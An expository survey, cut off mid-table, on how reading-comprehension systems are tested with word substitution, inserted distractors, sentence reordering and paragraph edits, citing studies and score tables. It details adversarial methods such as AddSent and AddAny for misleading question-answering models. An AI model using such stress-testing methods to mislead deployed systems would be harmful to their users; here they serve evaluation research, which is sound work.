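# Do distractors, reordering and paragraph edits expose the same weaknesses in reading-comprehension systems as word substitution?

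## What is tested, and what "the same weakness" can mean

Machine reading comprehension is the task of answering questions about a given passage. Researchers have worked on it with collections of real school exercises since the late 1990s. From about 2016, much larger datasets let them train neural networks, and by 2020 the best systems outscored the human baseline on the most widely used dataset. Other researchers then began to alter the passages to see how this affected the answers. A deliberate, controlled alteration of this kind is called an *intervention*. The most familiar one, *word substitution*, replaces single words or names and leaves the rest of the passage unchanged. Others insert a misleading sentence, shuffle the sentences or rewrite the paragraph.

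A short invented passage shows what is involved:

> The Harlow bridge was designed by Ada Finch in 1902. It was rebuilt by Tom Reyes after the flood of 1931. It carried trams until 1958.

The question is: who designed the Harlow bridge?

### The task and its scores

A system can answer in one of three formats. In the span format, it marks a stretch of the passage, here the words "Ada Finch". *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) is the standard dataset of this kind, with 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. In the multiple-choice format, the system picks from a list, such as Ada Finch, Tom Reyes and two other names. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) has 97,687 such questions, each with four options, taken from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. In free generation, the system writes an answer in its own words, as a chatbot does, and those words need not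 come from the passage.

Two further datasets require more than finding the right sentence. *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) contains 96,567 questions, which often need arithmetic and have spans, numbers or dates as answers. A system asked how many years passed between the design of the Harlow bridge and the flood must answer 29, which does not appear in the passage. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains 112,779 questions, most of which need facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. One of its test settings mixes those two paragraphs with eight retrieved ones and shuffles all ten, so the ordinary test already includes something like an intervention.

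Multiple choice needs only accuracy as a score. Span answers usually get two scores. *Exact match* is 1 if the predicted answer equals a reference answer and 0 otherwise. *F1* gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision (the share of predicted words that belong to the reference) with recall (the share of reference words that the prediction contains):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

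Suppose the reference is "Ada Finch" and a system returns "Ada Finch in 1902". Exact match is 0. Two of the four predicted words are right, so precision is 0.5, and both reference words are there, so recall is 1. F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 67 on the usual 0 to 100 scale. That seems fair for a correct answer with extra words. It would be less fair to give "16 million dollars" the same 67 when the reference is "12 million dollars", so Dua and colleagues set F1 to 0 whenever the numbers disagree. If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts.

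### Why a high score can mislead

Systems are usually tested on a random portion of the same collection that supplied the training questions. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), in *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*, point out that any cue the question writers accidentally left in the training data is probably in the test data too, so a system that relies on the cue is still marked correct. In their example, a system can often answer "Who scored the farthest goal?" correctly by returning the name next to the largest number and the word "goal".

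The number of questions that such tricks can answer depends partly on how the questions are labelled. In figures that Lai and colleagues compiled, 39.8% of SQuAD questions exactly match part of the article, compared with 15.8% in RACE. But Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled 192 SQuAD examples by hand and found some difference in wording or syntax between the question and the article in every one.

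A more direct check removes information that a reader would need. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, did this with BERT, an *encoder-only model*, which marks a span instead of generating text. They trained it on five datasets in turn. When they cut every test question to its first word, the model trained on Natural Questions (Google searches paired with Wikipedia text) still reached an F1 of 50.3, against 73.5 for the full question. They also wrote a rule that involves no learning about questions. It returns the first person named in the passage for "who", the first date for "when", and so on. On four of the five datasets, the rule's score was more than 40% of the trained model's. On the Harlow passage, it correctly returns Ada Finch.

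A system can also be right because it knew the answer beforehand. No system can have read about the Harlow bridge, which is invented, but many test questions are about real things. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested language models on 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, without the evidence passages. The models kept 64–89% of their above-chance AUC, a measure of how well a model's scores separate the "yes" cases from the "no" cases. The researchers found no sign of memorised test items and think general biomedical knowledge is the most likely explanation. A system that never uses the passage will look perfectly robust to every change that keeps the correct answer the same.

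### Sorting the interventions

Interventions may affect a single word, a phrase, a sentence or the whole paragraph. *Answer-preserving* interventions keep the correct answer the same, while *answer-changing* ones replace it with a different answer. Here are five versions of the Harlow passage.

| Intervention | The passage after the change | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Word substitution | The Harlow bridge was *planned* by Ada Finch in 1902. It was rebuilt by Tom Reyes after the flood of 1931. It carried trams until 1958. | Ada Finch |
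| Distractor | The Harlow bridge was designed by Ada Finch in 1902. It was rebuilt by Tom Reyes after the flood of 1931. It carried trams until 1958. *The Barlow bridge was designed by Leo Marsh in 1911.* | Ada Finch |
| Reordering | It was rebuilt by Tom Reyes after the flood of 1931. It carried trams until 1958. The Harlow bridge was designed by Ada Finch in 1902. | Ada Finch |
| Answer-preserving edit | Ada Finch drew the plans for the Harlow bridge in 1902. Tom Reyes rebuilt it after the flood of 1931, and trams crossed it until 1958. | Ada Finch |
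| Answer-changing edit | In 1902 the town rejected Ada Finch's design for the Harlow bridge and built Tom Reyes's instead. He rebuilt it after the flood of 1931. It carried trams until 1958. | Tom Reyes |

A *distractor* is inserted text that leaves the correct answer unchanged but may lead the system to a wrong one. (In multiple-choice tests, the word also means a wrong option.) Word substitution can either keep the correct answer or change it. Replacing the answer "Ada Finch" with "Mia Stone" in the passage, for example, makes Mia Stone the correct answer. The distinction between small and large units is also imprecise. Schlegel and colleagues change the answer by inserting one to four words, so that a player who "curled in" a goal now "almost curled in" a goal. This edit is tiny, but it belongs with the paragraph edits because it adds words instead of replacing them and reverses what the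 clause reports.

Whether an intervention preserves the answer also depends on the question. The reordered passage opens with an "It" that refers to nothing yet. This does no harm to the question about the designer, but a reader asked "Who rebuilt the Harlow bridge?" has to guess that "It" means the bridge in the last sentence. A tester therefore has to fix the expected answer before running the test. The framework in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) specifies the expected behaviour for each of its seven families of change. Changes meant to preserve meaning, such as padding the context with inessential text, must leave the original answer unchanged. For a family named Knowledge Boundary, a separate check must confirm that nobody could answer the question.

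Two crude rules show why the sorting matters. Suppose one system always returns the first person named in the passage, and another returns whoever follows the last "designed by". Both answer the original question correctly. The first system is still correct after the word substitution, the distractor and the answer-preserving edit, but it returns Tom Reyes when the sentences are reordered. The second is still correct after the reordering, but it finds no match when "designed" becomes "planned", and it returns Leo Marsh when the distractor is added. Both fail on the answer-changing edit. A tester who tried only word substitution would pass the first system and fail the second, though neither really reads the passage.

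### Too sensitive or not sensitive enough

A system can respond wrongly to an intervention in two ways. *Oversensitivity* means that its answer changes although the correct answer has not. *Undersensitivity* means that its answer stays the same although the correct answer has changed or can no longer be recovered from the passage. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) studied undersensitivity by altering the questions but not the passages. A BERT model correctly answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability when asked what Fort Caroline became after a Spanish attack, and gave the same answer with 99% probability when "Fort Caroline" was replaced with "Robert Oppenheimer".

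A system can pass a test for one of the two faults without using the passage. If it returned "Ada Finch" whatever the passage contained, it would show no oversensitivity on the Harlow question but would fail every edit that changes the answer. One system can also have the two faults to different degrees. *DuReader_robust* (2020), a Chinese dataset built to test robustness, has a separate subset for each. The baseline systems' performance fell much more on the subset for undersensitivity, which the paper calls "over-stability", than on the one for oversensitivity, which used paraphrased questions.

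The literature disagrees on how to classify distractors. Welbl and colleagues list them among the meaning-preserving changes, so a system that is misled by one is oversensitive. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017), which introduced the best-known distractor test, describes the same failure as "overstability", meaning that the system does not distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely resembles an answer. Both descriptions are accurate. The behaviour is oversensitive because the output changed when it should have stayed the same. The cause may well be a failure to distinguish "Harlow" from "Barlow", which would also make a system answer "Ada Finch" when asked who designed the Barlow bridge. The terms oversensitivity and undersensitivity are best kept for the behaviour, which a tester can observe, so two failures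 with opposite labels may have one cause.

### How hard the tester tries

Tests also differ in how the tester picks the changes. An *adversarial* test searches for or selects changes that make a particular system fail. Jia and Liang's main procedure, AddSent, prepares up to five human-approved distractors for a question, tries each on the system and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. It lowered the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75 to 36. Their variant AddOneSent is *semi-adversarial* because it adds one of the approved sentences at random, so the sentence is meant to mislead but isn't chosen for a particular system. A *non-adversarial* test applies its changes without regard to the system's answers. For example, Sen and Saffari shuffle the sentences of every passage.

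Selecting the worst of several results lowers scores by itself. Jia and Liang gave the same material to people, who scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs, 89.2 with a random distractor and 79.5 under AddSent. Most of the loss under AddSent comes from this selection rather than from readers being misled. If five groups of readers answer a question, at least one is likely to make a mistake, and a procedure that keeps the worst result will keep that mistake. So when an adversarial distractor lowers a system's score more than a random shuffle does, the gap reflects both the kind of change and the effort spent finding it. Selection also affects the clean scores on some datasets. Dua and colleagues let their question writers submit only questions that a baseline system, BiDAF, could not answer.

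### Four meanings of "the same weakness"

Suppose a tester has run word substitution and distractors on several systems and wants to know whether both tests expose the same weakness. "The same weakness" could mean at least four things.

"The same weakness" can mean that each intervention lowers a system's score by about the same amount on average. The usual measure is the *relative drop*, the score lost as a percentage of *clean accuracy* (the score on unmodified passages). A fall from 80 to 60 is a relative drop of 25%.

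"The same weakness" can mean that the tests rank systems the same way, so that those that hold up best under word substitution also hold up best under distractors. A buyer choosing between systems needs to know this and perhaps nothing more. In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) make a similar comparison between datasets. They say two benchmarks have high "concurrence" if they rank a set of modelling approaches similarly, and they found high concurrence even between datasets as different as SQuAD and HotpotQA. But they retrained every approach for each dataset, whereas an intervention tests one trained system on altered text. They also note that a system trained only on SQuAD does badly on other datasets. Rankings can agree even when performance drops sharply.

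"The same weakness" can mean *failures on the same questions*. Checking for this involves comparing *prediction flips*, answers that go from right to wrong or from wrong to right, on each question. If both interventions make a system fail on the same questions, running the second adds little. Jia and Liang also observed two systems failing on the same question under one intervention, but that is a different kind of overlap.

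"The same weakness" can mean a shared repair, where training a system to withstand word substitution also makes it withstand distractors. Developers want to know whether this happens, and testing for it comes closest to testing whether the failures have a common cause.

Two tests can easily expose the same weakness in one of these senses but not in another. For example, a system might answer ten questions correctly on the clean passages, then fail questions 1 to 4 under word substitution and questions 5 to 8 under distractors. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 60% both times, so the weakness is the same by average drop, but no question fails under both tests. A tester who stopped after word substitution would have counted questions 5 to 8 as safe. If a second system fails only question 1 under substitution and only question 5 under distractors, it scores 90% both times. Both tests then rank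 the two systems in the same order, even though they still cause failures on different questions.

Even when two interventions make a system fail on different questions, the failures may have the same cause. The "designed by" rule fails under substitution only where the tester found a synonym for the verb, and under distractors only where the inserted sentence repeats the phrase. In a large question set, those could be different questions. Yet teaching the system to check which bridge the sentence is about, whatever the verb, might fix both kinds of failure. Conversely, a system may fail on a question about a long, tangled passage under every intervention, but for a different reason each time.

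Even a shared repair needs careful interpretation. Jia and Liang trained a model to resist distractors placed at the end of a passage. When they moved the distractor to the front and changed the fake answers, the model did almost as badly as before training, so the repair did not carry over even within one kind of intervention. Welbl and colleagues, however, found that training against altered questions also improved their models on Jia and Liang's distractors. A repair is also useful only if the model remains accurate on unmodified data. In *Frustratingly Poor Performance of Reading Comprehension Models on Non-adversarial Examples* (2019), models trained on a modified version of RACE reached about 98% on test questions with the same modification but did little better than guessing on the ordinary RACE test.

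## Replacing words and names: the baseline for comparison

Word substitution is a useful baseline because it disturbs a passage less than the other interventions do. The sentences keep their grammar, their order and roughly their length, so a wrong answer has few possible causes. What a substitution tests depends on whether the tester swaps a word for a synonym, swaps it for a neighbour in an embedding space, renames people and places, or replaces the answer itself.

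### Building the substitutions

In the Harlow passage, "designed" became "planned". A synonym must have the same part of speech and inflection as the original word and mean the same thing in that sentence. A thesaurus may offer "intended" for "designed", which works in "designed to carry trams" but not for a bridge designed by Ada Finch. Blohm, Jagfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Attention-based Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, avoided such mistakes by writing 51 substitution rules by hand. They applied the rules to MovieQA, a dataset of questions about film plots with five answer options each. The accuracy of their ensembles (groups of models that vote on the answer) fell by less than one percentage point, in one case from 82.6% to 81.7%.

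The rules altered only a quarter of the questions, so the small overall drop doesn't show that the models were nearly immune. If the whole loss came from that quarter, the drop there was between two and three and a half points. The test was also mild, because the rules changed common words in the questions and did not change the plots. Blohm and colleagues think the drop was small because the models used pretrained *embeddings*, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together.

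A program can also use embeddings to automate substitution, replacing each word with one of its nearest neighbours. But words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts. "Demolished" may be a near neighbour of "rebuilt", and 1903 of 1902. So the tester has to check the meaning as well as the part of speech, or the "correct" answer may no longer be correct. In an extreme case, Blohm and colleagues took the plot sentence to which a model gave most weight and replaced its most important words with random ones. With ten or more replacements, accuracy fell to about 30%. But a human annotator who tried 20 such questions also did far worse once more than five words had changed, probably because the passages no longer contained the answers.

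If a tester renames Ada Finch to Mia Stone, a later "Finch" must become "Stone", the name must change in the question too, and pronouns must still fit. The number of *tokens* in the name also matters. Tokens are the whole words or fragments into which a language model splits its text, and a name made of many fragments may be harder to reproduce. Names with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens. In the name lists of *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026), "Einstein" is one token for Qwen3-8B-Base, while "Beyoncé" is two, as many as "Emily Dickinson". A tester who wants to measure only the effect of a name's familiarity should keep the number of tokens constant.

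A replacement answer should also be of the same type as the original (a person for a person, a date for a date) and should not already occur in the passage. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, automated these checks and produced 99,094 altered examples from SQuAD and the trivia dataset TriviaQA. All 200 examples in a random audit passed the automatic checks. But replacing Chicago with Amritsar as David Soul's birthplace produced a passage that placed Amritsar in Illinois and mentioned the "Amritsar White Sox". A system that still answers "Chicago" may do so because the passage makes no sense.

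### Three sources of new names

In *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021) tested BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, on five datasets. They selected test questions whose answer was a person, an organisation or a place such as a city or country. A program then replaced the answer's name throughout the passage, the question and the reference answer, taking account of gender for first names and replacing cities with cities. The rest of the passage stayed the same, so the models only had to mark the same position as before.

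The new names came from three sources. Names from other test answers were already part of the dataset. Names from external databases, such as official US lists of first names and surnames, were real but mostly absent from the training answers. Random strings such as "Uqlcs" had the same length and capitalisation as the original and were nobody's name. For each source, Yan and colleagues built five altered test sets and averaged the scores, so the test is non-adversarial. These are BERT's exact-match scores:

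| Names in the passage | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | SearchQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.2 | 64.4 | 60.0 | 69.5 | 73.4 |
| From other test answers | 78.7 | 62.0 | 56.8 | 53.6 | 59.0 |
| From databases | 78.8 | 62.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 | 50.4 |
| Random strings | 76.9 | 59.0 | 49.5 | 23.6 | 25.4 |

With random strings, the relative drop is 5% on SQuAD and 65% on TriviaQA. The difference is probably due to how the datasets were built. For SQuAD, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, annotators marked the answer in the passage. SearchQA and TriviaQA were built with *distant supervision*, which means collecting texts that contain the answer string and assuming that they answer the question. Many of these texts don't contain enough evidence to do so. Yan and colleagues suspect that this leads models to learn which names tend to be answers.

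The three sources of replacement names help separate memory for particular names from trouble with unfamiliar ones. A name taken from another test answer is familiar, but anything the model had learned about the original person no longer helps. On TriviaQA, this replacement lowers BERT's score by 14.4 points. Database names lower it by another 8.6 points. This further loss must come from the names themselves, since knowledge about the original person was already useless, and 93% of the tokens in the database names never occurred in a training answer. Random strings lower the score by 25 points more. On SQuAD, the corresponding drops are 2.5, 0 and about 2 points.

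These subtractions are approximate. A familiar replacement has its own associations, so part of the 14.4 points may come from a misleading new name rather than the loss of the old one. BERT also tokenizes random strings differently from ordinary names. It has many common names whole in its vocabulary but has to assemble "Uqlcs" from fragments. Yan and colleagues matched the number of characters but not tokens, so the 25 points could reflect rarer tokens, more tokens, or both.

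BERT's errors were mostly wrong names rather than correct names with extra words. When names in TriviaQA passages were replaced with random strings, 87% of its errors shared no word with the correct answer, up from 69% on the original passages.

Replacing place names lowered scores the most. With replacement names from a database, BERT's TriviaQA score fell by 36.3 points for places, 19.0 for people and 16.8 for organisations. When people's names were replaced, BERT scored 9.8 points lower on TriviaQA with Chinese names in Roman letters than with US names. Some of the losses may come from passages where the program missed a mention of the name, which a manual check found in 13% of 30 TriviaQA examples with people's names. For places, however, the program found every mention in 97% of the examples checked, and the drop was still the largest.

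The choice of new names can greatly affect how models compare. On unmodified TriviaQA, RoBERTa scored 78.6 and SpanBERT 79.1. Each lost about 11 points when names were replaced with names from other test answers, so they would look equally robust in a test that used only familiar names. With random strings, however, RoBERTa fell to 35.6 and SpanBERT only to 51.9. Yan and colleagues attribute SpanBERT's advantage to its pretraining, in which it had to fill in whole missing phrases. The large version of BERT was no more robust to random strings on TriviaQA than the base version, losing 48.4 points compared with 48.0.

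### Answers from memory

All three of these models select a span of the passage as their answer, so they cannot return a name that has been removed from it, but a model that generates its answer can. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) gave one such model, T5, passages in which they had replaced the answer. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, T5 still answers "Germany".

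To the passage, this does almost the same thing as renaming. The difference lies in what the researchers count. They take only the questions that the model answered correctly before the change, and compute a *memorization ratio*:

memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

If a model answers 100 such questions after the change and gives the original answer to 20, the substitute to 48 and something else to 32, the ratio is 20 / (20 + 48), or about 29%. Longpre and colleagues measured 29.5% for a T5 model on the Natural Questions examples it had been trained on. On new questions, the ratio was 27.1% when the answer had occurred in the training data and 1.5% when it had not. So when the model gave the original answer, it had usually learned that answer while training for this task. A T5 model trained on NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles,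 gave the original answer up to 75% of the time.

The ratio excludes the 32 other answers in the example, although most of them would be wrong. A low memorization ratio therefore doesn't mean that a system copes with the change, which matters when a tester compares types of model. A RoBERTa model that marks spans had a ratio close to zero, as expected, but it gave neither the original nor the substitute answer to at least 15% of the questions it had previously got right. On NewsQA, which it had not been trained on, the figure was 27%.

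An answer that matches neither the original name nor its replacement is not always a reading failure. Longpre and colleagues also replaced answers with aliases, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", which doesn't change the facts. T5's answer matched neither name at least 15% of the time, but in a sample of 40 of these answers, 40% were variants of the original name that exact match had rejected. The altered passages are also somewhat noisy. Human readers picked the intended answer in 82% of the passages with an ordinary substitution, compared with 91% of the originals.

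Larger models relied on memory more. Between the 60-million-parameter and 11-billion-parameter versions of T5, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% on questions whose answers had appeared in training. The ratio also depended on the *retriever*, the search program that chose a passage for each training question in these experiments. The worse the retriever, the higher the ratio. If the passages often lack the answer, a model can reduce its training errors on those questions only by memorizing answers, so it learns to rely on memory. The same explanation fits Yan and colleagues' results on SearchQA and TriviaQA. Training on passages that always contained the answer kept the ratio low, as did training on substituted passages.

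Keeping the original answer can even be sensible. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a date or number with a name, T5 gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training data. This counts as reliance on memory in the ratio, but few users would want "the United Nations" as the answer to a question about a date.

### The effect in newer models

T5 and BERT are small and old by current standards. Three studies from September and October 2026 test newer models, but none computes the memorization ratio.

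The nearest equivalent is *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026), which took 100 passages on well-known subjects, mostly from Wikipedia, and replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones. Rules kept the altered passages coherent, so that totals still added up and events stayed in order. Nine models answered 12 questions on each original passage and on ten invented versions of it. On questions that required reasoning and whose answer changed with the passage, every model lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points. Across all questions, the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, a relative drop of under 4% but a 78% increase in errors.

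On those reasoning questions, the models repeated the original answer in only 1.0% to 3.2% of their failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed about 325 of 3,000 altered questions and gave the original answer in six or seven of them. With about 2,675 correct answers, its memorization ratio would be about 0.2%. The comparison with T5 is rough because the older ratio covers only questions that the model first answered correctly, and because Tighidet and colleagues told their models to use only the document. The figure may also be low because the altered passages contained no familiar names to trigger a memory. The researchers tested this by keeping the real names and changing only the numbers and dates. The four models they tried still gave the original answer in only about 2% to 3% of failures.

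Changing names alone can still lower scores. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) describes a test of 508 multiple-choice questions about scenes, in which the researchers replaced the characters' names, aliases and titles consistently. Four models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, lost between 3.5 and 9.7 points on average, with their optional reasoning step switched off. A fifth, which the researchers had trained for the task, kept its overall accuracy.

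Whether larger models still rely more on memory is harder to say. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models one-sentence contradictions such as "The capital of Poland is London", then asked about the capital. Larger models gave the remembered answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53. Part of this effect may simply reflect that many small models did not know the facts and so had no remembered answer to give. Further training after pretraining made Qwen3 models rely less on memory and one group of Ministral-3 models rely more. The wording of the question alone could shift a model's reliance on memory by 80 percentage points or more. When the researchers replaced the single sentence with a fluent passage supporting the false claim, all 31 models became more likely to follow the text. One-sentence tests therefore probably exaggerate how much a model would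 rely on memory with a full passage.

These results suggest that familiar content still helps current models, by several points in most of the tests. Longpre and colleagues found that T5 often repeated remembered answers, but current models seem to do this rarely when they have a full passage and clear instructions to use it.

### What substitution can and cannot reach

Substitution can show that a system relies on remembered facts, familiar names or words shared between the question and passage. The evidence here is weakest for shared words, because Blohm and colleagues replaced only common words in questions.

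Substitution keeps sentences in their original order, so it cannot expose a system that depends on that order. The crude rule from the Harlow example, which returns the first person named, passes the renaming test with a memorization ratio of 0. Substitution also adds no competing sentence and leaves each clause's structure unchanged. It can show that a system confuses two names already in the passage, as BERT often did, but not how the system would respond if a third name were added.

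Each weakness leads to a prediction about the other interventions. The first three rows of the table describe weaknesses that substitution can expose, and the rest describe weaknesses it misses.

| Weakness | Substitution that exposes it | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on remembered facts | A new answer in a familiar passage | The system misses edits that change the answer, but distractors and reordering do little harm |
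| Reliance on familiar names | Unfamiliar names for familiar ones | A distractor with a familiar name misleads the system more than one with an invented name |
| Reliance on shared words | Synonyms for words that the question and passage share | Distractors that repeat the question's words mislead the system, and rewording the paragraph lowers its score |
| Reliance on position | None | Reordering lowers the score of a system that passes every substitution test |
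| Acceptance of a near match | None, unless the passage already contains one | An added sentence about a similar person or thing draws the system to a wrong answer |
| Neglect of words that qualify or reverse a statement | None, if the substitution keeps the structure of the clause | The system keeps its old answer after an edit such as "almost" or "rejected" |
| Difficulty with longer passages | None | Even harmless extra text lowers the score |

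## Inserting distracting text

Unlike word substitution, a distractor gives a system a second sentence that looks like an answer. In AddSent, Jia and Liang build this sentence from the question instead of the passage.

### Building the distractor

Suppose the question is again "Who designed the Harlow bridge?" AddSent has four steps.

1. A program alters the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, which it looks up in the dictionary database WordNet, and swaps names and numbers for near neighbours in an embedding space. "Harlow" might become "Barlow", which gives "Who designed the Barlow bridge?"
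2. The program picks a fake answer of the right type from a fixed list of 26. In the original list the fake person is always "Jeff Dean", but Leo Marsh will do here.
3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "Leo Marsh designed the Barlow bridge."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the statement independently. Three others then reject any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer.

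The approved sentence goes at the end of the passage because, in the middle, it could change what a later pronoun seems to refer to. If the Barlow sentence came second in the Harlow passage, "It was rebuilt by Tom Reyes" would seem to be about the Barlow bridge.

The first step keeps the original answer correct. "Leo Marsh designed the Harlow bridge" would contradict the passage, but a statement about the Barlow bridge does not. AddSent needs embedding neighbours that differ in meaning from the original word, which are the ones word substitution has to avoid. It fails when the new word means the same as the old one. Jia and Liang checked 100 distractors that had misled one of their models and found one such failure, in which the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

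AddSent keeps the most damaging of the approved sentences, and AddOneSent keeps a random one. A third version, AddAny, drops the requirement that the added text make sense. It starts with ten random common words and replaces them one at a time. At each position it tries 20 other common words and every word of the question, then keeps whichever lowers the model's expected F1 the most. This can take thousands of model queries per question and requires access to the probabilities the model assigns to different answers. The search produces gibberish full of words from the question. A variant called AddCommon runs the same search with common words only.

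### Results on the models of 2017

AddSent lowered the average score of sixteen models from 75 to 36 on 1,000 SQuAD questions. AddOneSent lowered it to about 47. Scores also fell for the twelve models that had not been used to develop the test. The ReasoNet ensemble, which scored highest on clean passages, dropped from 81.1 to 39.4 with AddSent. Two versions of Mnemonic Reader scored highest with AddSent, at about 46, although they ranked fourth and seventh on clean passages.

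Jia and Liang ran AddAny on just four models, because not every model revealed its probabilities. These are the F1 scores:

| Added text | Match-LSTM | Match-LSTM ensemble | BiDAF | BiDAF ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 |
| One approved sentence at random (AddOneSent) | 39.0 | 41.8 | 45.7 | 46.9 |
| The most damaging approved sentence (AddSent) | 27.3 | 29.4 | 34.3 | 34.2 |
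| Ten common words (AddCommon) | 38.9 | 51.0 | 41.7 | 52.6 |
| Ten words, including question words (AddAny) | 7.6 | 11.7 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

The average under AddAny is about 7. All of these models predate BERT, so their scores are not estimates of how current systems would perform.

Examples that misled one model tended to mislead the others. When AddSent picked its sentences to defeat one of the four models, each of the other three scored 5 to 10 points lower than with a random approved sentence. AddAny's word sequences transferred less well. The BiDAF ensemble scored 2.7 on the sequences tailored to it, but between 46 and 61 on those tailored to the other three models. AddSent therefore seems to exploit a weakness that the models share, while much of AddAny's effect depends on the peculiarities of the model it targets.

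### Competition between sentences

A distractor takes its wording from the question, so it can mislead a system that relies on shared words. Suppose a system returns the name in the sentence that shares the most words with the question, counting only "designed", "Harlow" and "bridge" and ignoring "who" and "the". The first sentence of the passage contains all three words and the distractor only two, so the system correctly returns Ada Finch. But if that first sentence had read "The Harlow crossing was planned by Ada Finch", it would share only "Harlow", and the system would return Leo Marsh.

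The errors of the 2017 models fit this explanation. When AddSent turned a right answer into a wrong one, the models took the wrong answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. The added sentence caused fewer errors when the original passage repeated the question's wording. Of the questions that the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly, 41.5% shared a sequence of four words with the passage, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. Short questions also led to fewer errors, probably because changing one word of a short question leaves the distractor with little overlap with the question.

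Overlap with the question explains only part of the drop, though. AddCommon, which doesn't let the search use question words, lowered the four-model average from about 76 to 46, and allowing those words in AddAny lowered it further to 7. With thousands of attempts, a search can apparently find words that lower a model's score even when they have little to do with the question.

A distractor also makes the passage longer, which could lower accuracy by itself. Jia and Liang did not test harmless sentences of the same length. *EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of length from that of content. It uses 1,273 MedQA exam questions, each describing a patient and offering four answers, and adds to each case an irrelevant sentence that brings a wrong option to mind. In one example, the patient's aunt has a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers, and the model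 changes its answer from "smudge cells" to "teardrop cells".

The researchers then blocked the models' *attention* to the added sentence. Attention is how a language model draws on earlier parts of its input, so blocking it hides the sentence without shortening the input. Average accuracy across four models rose from 40.8% to 64.4%, close to the level without a distractor. Almost all of the loss therefore came from the models' use of that sentence. The case descriptions do not state the answers, so these questions test medical knowledge and reasoning as well as reading.

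The distractors also pushed models toward the intended wrong answers. When the added sentences attributed a medical detail to someone other than the patient, Qwen3-8B chose the targeted wrong option for 59.5% of questions, up from 17.7% without the distractor. One model wrote in its reasoning that a parrot mentioned in the text was a red herring, but still used it as a clue.

### Irrelevant text without a rival answer

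Competition requires a *rival answer*, a wrong answer that the added text suggests. Text without one can still do harm. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens in open models, mostly with about seven or eight billion parameters and no training to follow instructions. Their main tests concern factual recall, not reading. For example, a model has to complete "The capital of Germany is", and the researchers measure the change in the *logit* of "Berlin". The logit is the score the model uses to calculate the word's probability.

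| Text added before "The capital of Germany is" | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

The longer sentence about computers is nearly as harmful as the false claim about Munich. The sentence about France helps, presumably because it shows the kind of answer wanted. In a reading test, AddSent would try to mislead the system by inserting a sentence about something similar, so related sentences are harmful in some tasks but not all.

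Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the damage to a few *attention heads*, the separate units that carry out attention. When irrelevant text is present, these heads attend partly to it. They then promote words connected with computers, but "Berlin" loses support mainly because the heads pass on less information from the question, so irrelevant text can weaken the right answer without offering a wrong one.

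The researchers also tried to repair the damage in a reading task. They gave four models HotpotQA questions with the two necessary paragraphs and some unnecessary ones, and stopped about ten of these heads from attending to the context. With eight unnecessary paragraphs, scores rose by 20 to 34 points. With four, no score changed by more than 4 points, and one model's score fell. The heads found in factual recall clearly matter for reading as well, but the repair is too inconsistent to show that the mechanism is the same.

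### Related topics and rival answers

A test of whether related text does more harm than unrelated text has to keep the amount of added text constant. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) did this in *MUDDLE*, using 270 questions about 85 long documents. They asked each question with the source document alone, with two or four further documents on the same topic, and with two or four random documents. The random documents were the same-topic documents of other questions, so the two kinds were similar in origin and length. A language model and human reviewers checked that the same-topic documents did not contain the answer. This is a reading comprehension test because the models are told to use only the documents. About half the questions ask for a stated fact and the rest require combining information.

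These are the percentages of correct answers, as judged by another language model:

| Documents in the prompt | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 76.3 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Source and two random | 76.7 | 72.2 | 72.6 |
| Source and two on the same topic | 73.7 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| Source and four random | 74.8 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
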